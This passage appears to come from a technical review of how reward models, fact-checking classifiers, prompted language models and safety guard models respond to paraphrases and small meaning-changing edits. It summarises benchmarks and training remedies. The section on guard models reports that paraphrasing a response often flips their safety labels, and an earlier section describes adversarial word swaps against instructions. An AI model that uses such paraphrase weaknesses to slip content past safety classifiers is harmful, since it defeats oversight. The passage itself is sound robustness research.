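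On a reconstruction of reWordBench, Crome was ahead on 21 of 23 changes, although it had not trained on any of them. Part of this lead reflects better ranking in general. Relative to their RewardBench averages in the table, the normal model lost 26% of its accuracy on the changed texts, RRM lost 22% and Crome lost 17%. (The paper calculates the loss differently and gives a smaller difference between RRM and Crome, 21.5% against 19.8%.) Crome did not lower accuracy on the original texts, whereas the paraphrase penalty did.

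Srivastava and colleagues also trained a version on the quality edits alone, without ties, and it did worse on both benchmarks than every version with ties. Ties between answers placed under unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench average. Ties made by rewriting the worse answer until its content matched the better one gave the best result on reWordBench. They also tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase, but warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change an answer's quality.

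They don't report a version trained on ties without quality edits, so the comparison doesn't show whether such training would make a reward model obstinate, which would be the equivalent of the tradeoff that Chen and colleagues found. It does show that adding ties, which teach the model what doesn't matter, leaves it less fickle than training on quality edits alone.

### Do reward models notice errors?

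RewardBench tests obstinacy only indirectly, because its better and worse answers are often separate texts rather than small edits of each other. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) includes a more direct test, which inserts one factual error or piece of harmful content at a random position in a long answer. Testers can then see whether detection depends on the position of the insertion or the length of the answer. Nobody appears to have run such a test on models trained with Crome or with the paraphrase penalty.

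Deliberately inserted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones. For its factual questions, *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared wrong answers a language model gave on its own with wrong answers it gave when told to include subtle errors. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were natural, although the difference was not large. Crome trains on flaws that a language model inserted deliberately, so it could help less with the errors that matter in practice.

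Some reward models' scores depend surprisingly little on the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), removing the question changed the scores of maths solutions less than changing the numbers in it did. The scores therefore seem to depend mostly on the solution and on whether its numbers match those in the question. Crome's unrelated questions could reduce this weakness, because the model gets the same answers with and without a question that fits.

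*Reward Under Attack* (2026) found both stability and obstinacy in two process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Rewording rarely moved their scores by more than 0.1, but many solutions with faulty logic kept high scores.

### Detecting unsupported claims

CPIL, the fact-checking method from the June 2026 paper *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection*, trains its classifier in two stages. The first is contrastive, and its hard negatives are pairs of claims about the same document, only one of which the document supports. If $d^+$ is the distance between paraphrases and $d^-$ the distance between the two claims, it minimises

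$$\max\big(0,\; d^+ - d^- + 1.5\big).$$

The second stage trains the classifier on the correct labels. As with BAT, the paper defines $d$ as cosine similarity, but the formula only makes sense if $d$ is a distance. The margin of 1.5 is stricter than BAT's margin of 1. Even if the paraphrases coincide, the loss is zero only when the two claims are at least 120 degrees apart, whereas a margin of 1 would require 90 degrees.

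CPIL used about 1% of a dataset of 16,700 labelled examples and reached an average F1 score of 79.1 across eleven test datasets. The best earlier detector in the comparison scored 77.1 with far more labelled data. Pairing examples at random, based only on their labels, gave 77.4. Most of CPIL's lead over random pairing comes from one dataset based on CNN news stories, where CPIL scored 92.0 and random pairing scored 77.2. On the other ten, its lead averaged only about 0.4 points, so the evidence for same-document negatives is weaker than the overall average suggests.

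The paper reports F1 only on ordinary claims, so we don't know whether CPIL's detector changes its output less often when someone rewords a claim, or more often when someone changes a name or date in it.

### How stable prompted language models are

Many developers no longer train a classifier for each task. Instead, they give a language model an instruction, such as to label a review as positive or negative, followed by the text. A small edit to the instruction can then cause a failure too, and an error in how the model interprets the instruction can affect every text it classifies.

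Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, edited only the instructions for three classification tasks. They searched for the edits that did the most damage to two open models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5. The models lost an average of 17% of their accuracy with word swaps in the style of TextFooler and 8% with misspellings.

The best remedy was to have a language model repair the instruction before using it. Repeated repair reduced the average loss by 44%, or by 59% after fine-tuning the model on pairs of damaged and intact texts. Training the model to give damaged and intact instructions similar internal vectors reduced the loss by 34%. Agrawal and colleagues tested only edits that were supposed to be harmless, and didn't check whether a model that has learned to undo edits would also undo a deliberate change to the task.

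Larger models are more stable, but not completely stable. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, changed the names or number formats in 677 school maths problems, and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters changed their answers on between 28.8% and 45.1% of the problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used similar problems and found that stronger models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, handled rewording well.

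How much accuracy a model loses also depends on the type of edit and how the model is run. In *Brittlebench*, the most harmful of three kinds of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.4 points on average, but GPT-5's by 5.7 points when it ran with minimal reasoning. Reasoning step by step made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate, but reduced its average loss from typos and similar edits only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

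*Brittlebench* also estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not. The estimate is

$$\text{brittleness} = \frac{\text{average variance of } Y \text{ across versions of the same question}}{\text{total variance of } Y}.$$

A question adds nothing to the numerator of this fraction if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and adds the most if the model gets it right in half of the versions. The fraction was about half for most open models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. These are upper limits, because each version ran only once and some answers might have changed on a second run of the same text.

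### Changed answers that cancel out

Average accuracy can hide much of this instability. In October 2026, Tran reported early results from a study of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. One type of edit replaced a word with one that people often confuse with it, such as "off" for "of". Average accuracy fell by only 0.85 points, or about ten questions, but each model changed around fifty answers.

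The two numbers are compatible because an edit can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. For example, 30 newly wrong answers and 20 newly right ones would make 50 changes and a net loss of 10. The edit would look nearly harmless to someone who compared only the two accuracies, although it affected about 4% of the questions.

Much of the recent work on language models reports the difference in accuracy before and after an edit. This can make the models look less fickle than they are, because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. An attack success rate avoids this problem because it doesn't count newly right answers. Comparing the answers question by question requires no extra runs of the model.

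### How responsive prompted language models are

Far fewer studies test edits that should change a language model's output. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested both kinds of edit on programming tasks given to six leading models of the time. They ran each generated program on the original task's tests, so a program that still passed after the task had changed was evidence of obstinacy.

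When Ismailov and Asanova flipped one quantifier (a word such as "all" or "some") to change a task's meaning, only 54% of the models' programs responded to the change. The versions of the models trained for extra reasoning responded less often than the ordinary ones. Even with 90% of a task description deleted, the models passed the original tests in 85% of cases. Nobody could reliably infer the full task from what was left, so the models had probably learned many of these tasks during training. The 54% response rate may therefore overstate how obstinate the models would be on new tasks.

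*Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) also provides some evidence from text classification. It used GPT-4 to edit messages so that their sentiment reversed, and prompted several models to classify the edited versions. The F1 scores of mid-sized and open models fell sharply. Some errors were incomplete outputs, which are not obstinate failures. Some edits may also have been unclear, since people rated the clarity of the reversal at 0.79 out of 1, while language models acting as judges rated it at 0.98.

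The newest models in these two studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Stability tests cover newer models, though the latest in *Brittlebench* are from late 2025. No study seems to have measured both fickleness and obstinacy in a current model on the classification tasks that Chen and colleagues used.

### Safety classifiers

*Guarding the Meaning* measured how consistently six open guard models scored paraphrases of the same chatbot response, then trained guard models to be more consistent. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

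The main measure is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase changes the label. It was below 1% for responses that a guard model had confidently scored as safe, but between 36% and 75% for those it had confidently scored as unsafe. The higher rates may come from very few responses, since several are round numbers such as 50% and 75%.

The remedy is the one-sided training described earlier. If $p_i$ is the score of the $i$-th of $n$ paraphrases and $\hat{p}$ the shared target, the loss is

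$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert p_i - \hat{p} \rvert .$$

This loss doesn't use correct labels, so the result depends on the choice of target. Using the average score as the target made the guard models very consistent, but partly by pushing all the scores towards "safe", which is a milder version of the constant classifier. Some models no longer gave any response a confidently unsafe score, and accuracy on a separate safety test fell by about one point.

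The researchers therefore chose a more cautious target. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile of the scores, so that the outliers don't raise it. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th percentile. Otherwise it is slightly below the middle. The table gives the results for the larger model of each family. The label-change rate is an average over responses that the guard model originally scored as safe, unsafe or in between.

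| Guard model | Label changes, before | Label changes, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |

Accuracy rose slightly, so these guard models did not become consistent just by giving everything one label. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar writing styles. All six models changed their labels less often on responses they had confidently labeled unsafe, but three changed them more often on responses they had confidently labeled safe.

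Some of the training paraphrases probably changed the meaning. A small language model filtered them, but on a standard test, people had rated only 64% of the accepted pairs as very similar. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but rejected most of the good pairs.

The researchers also tried temperature scaling, which makes a classifier's probabilities more or less extreme but never moves one across 50%, so it can't change any label. With ShieldGemma, the share of in-between responses whose labels changed fell from 50% to 3% after scaling. The drop must therefore come from sorting the responses into different confidence groups.

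*Guarding the Meaning* doesn't test small edits that make a safe response unsafe, or the reverse, so its results don't show whether the training increased obstinacy. Accuracy on ordinary responses can't show this either, because SAFER also kept its accuracy while its antonym rate rose. A contrast set of responses, with labels checked by people, would measure obstinacy directly.
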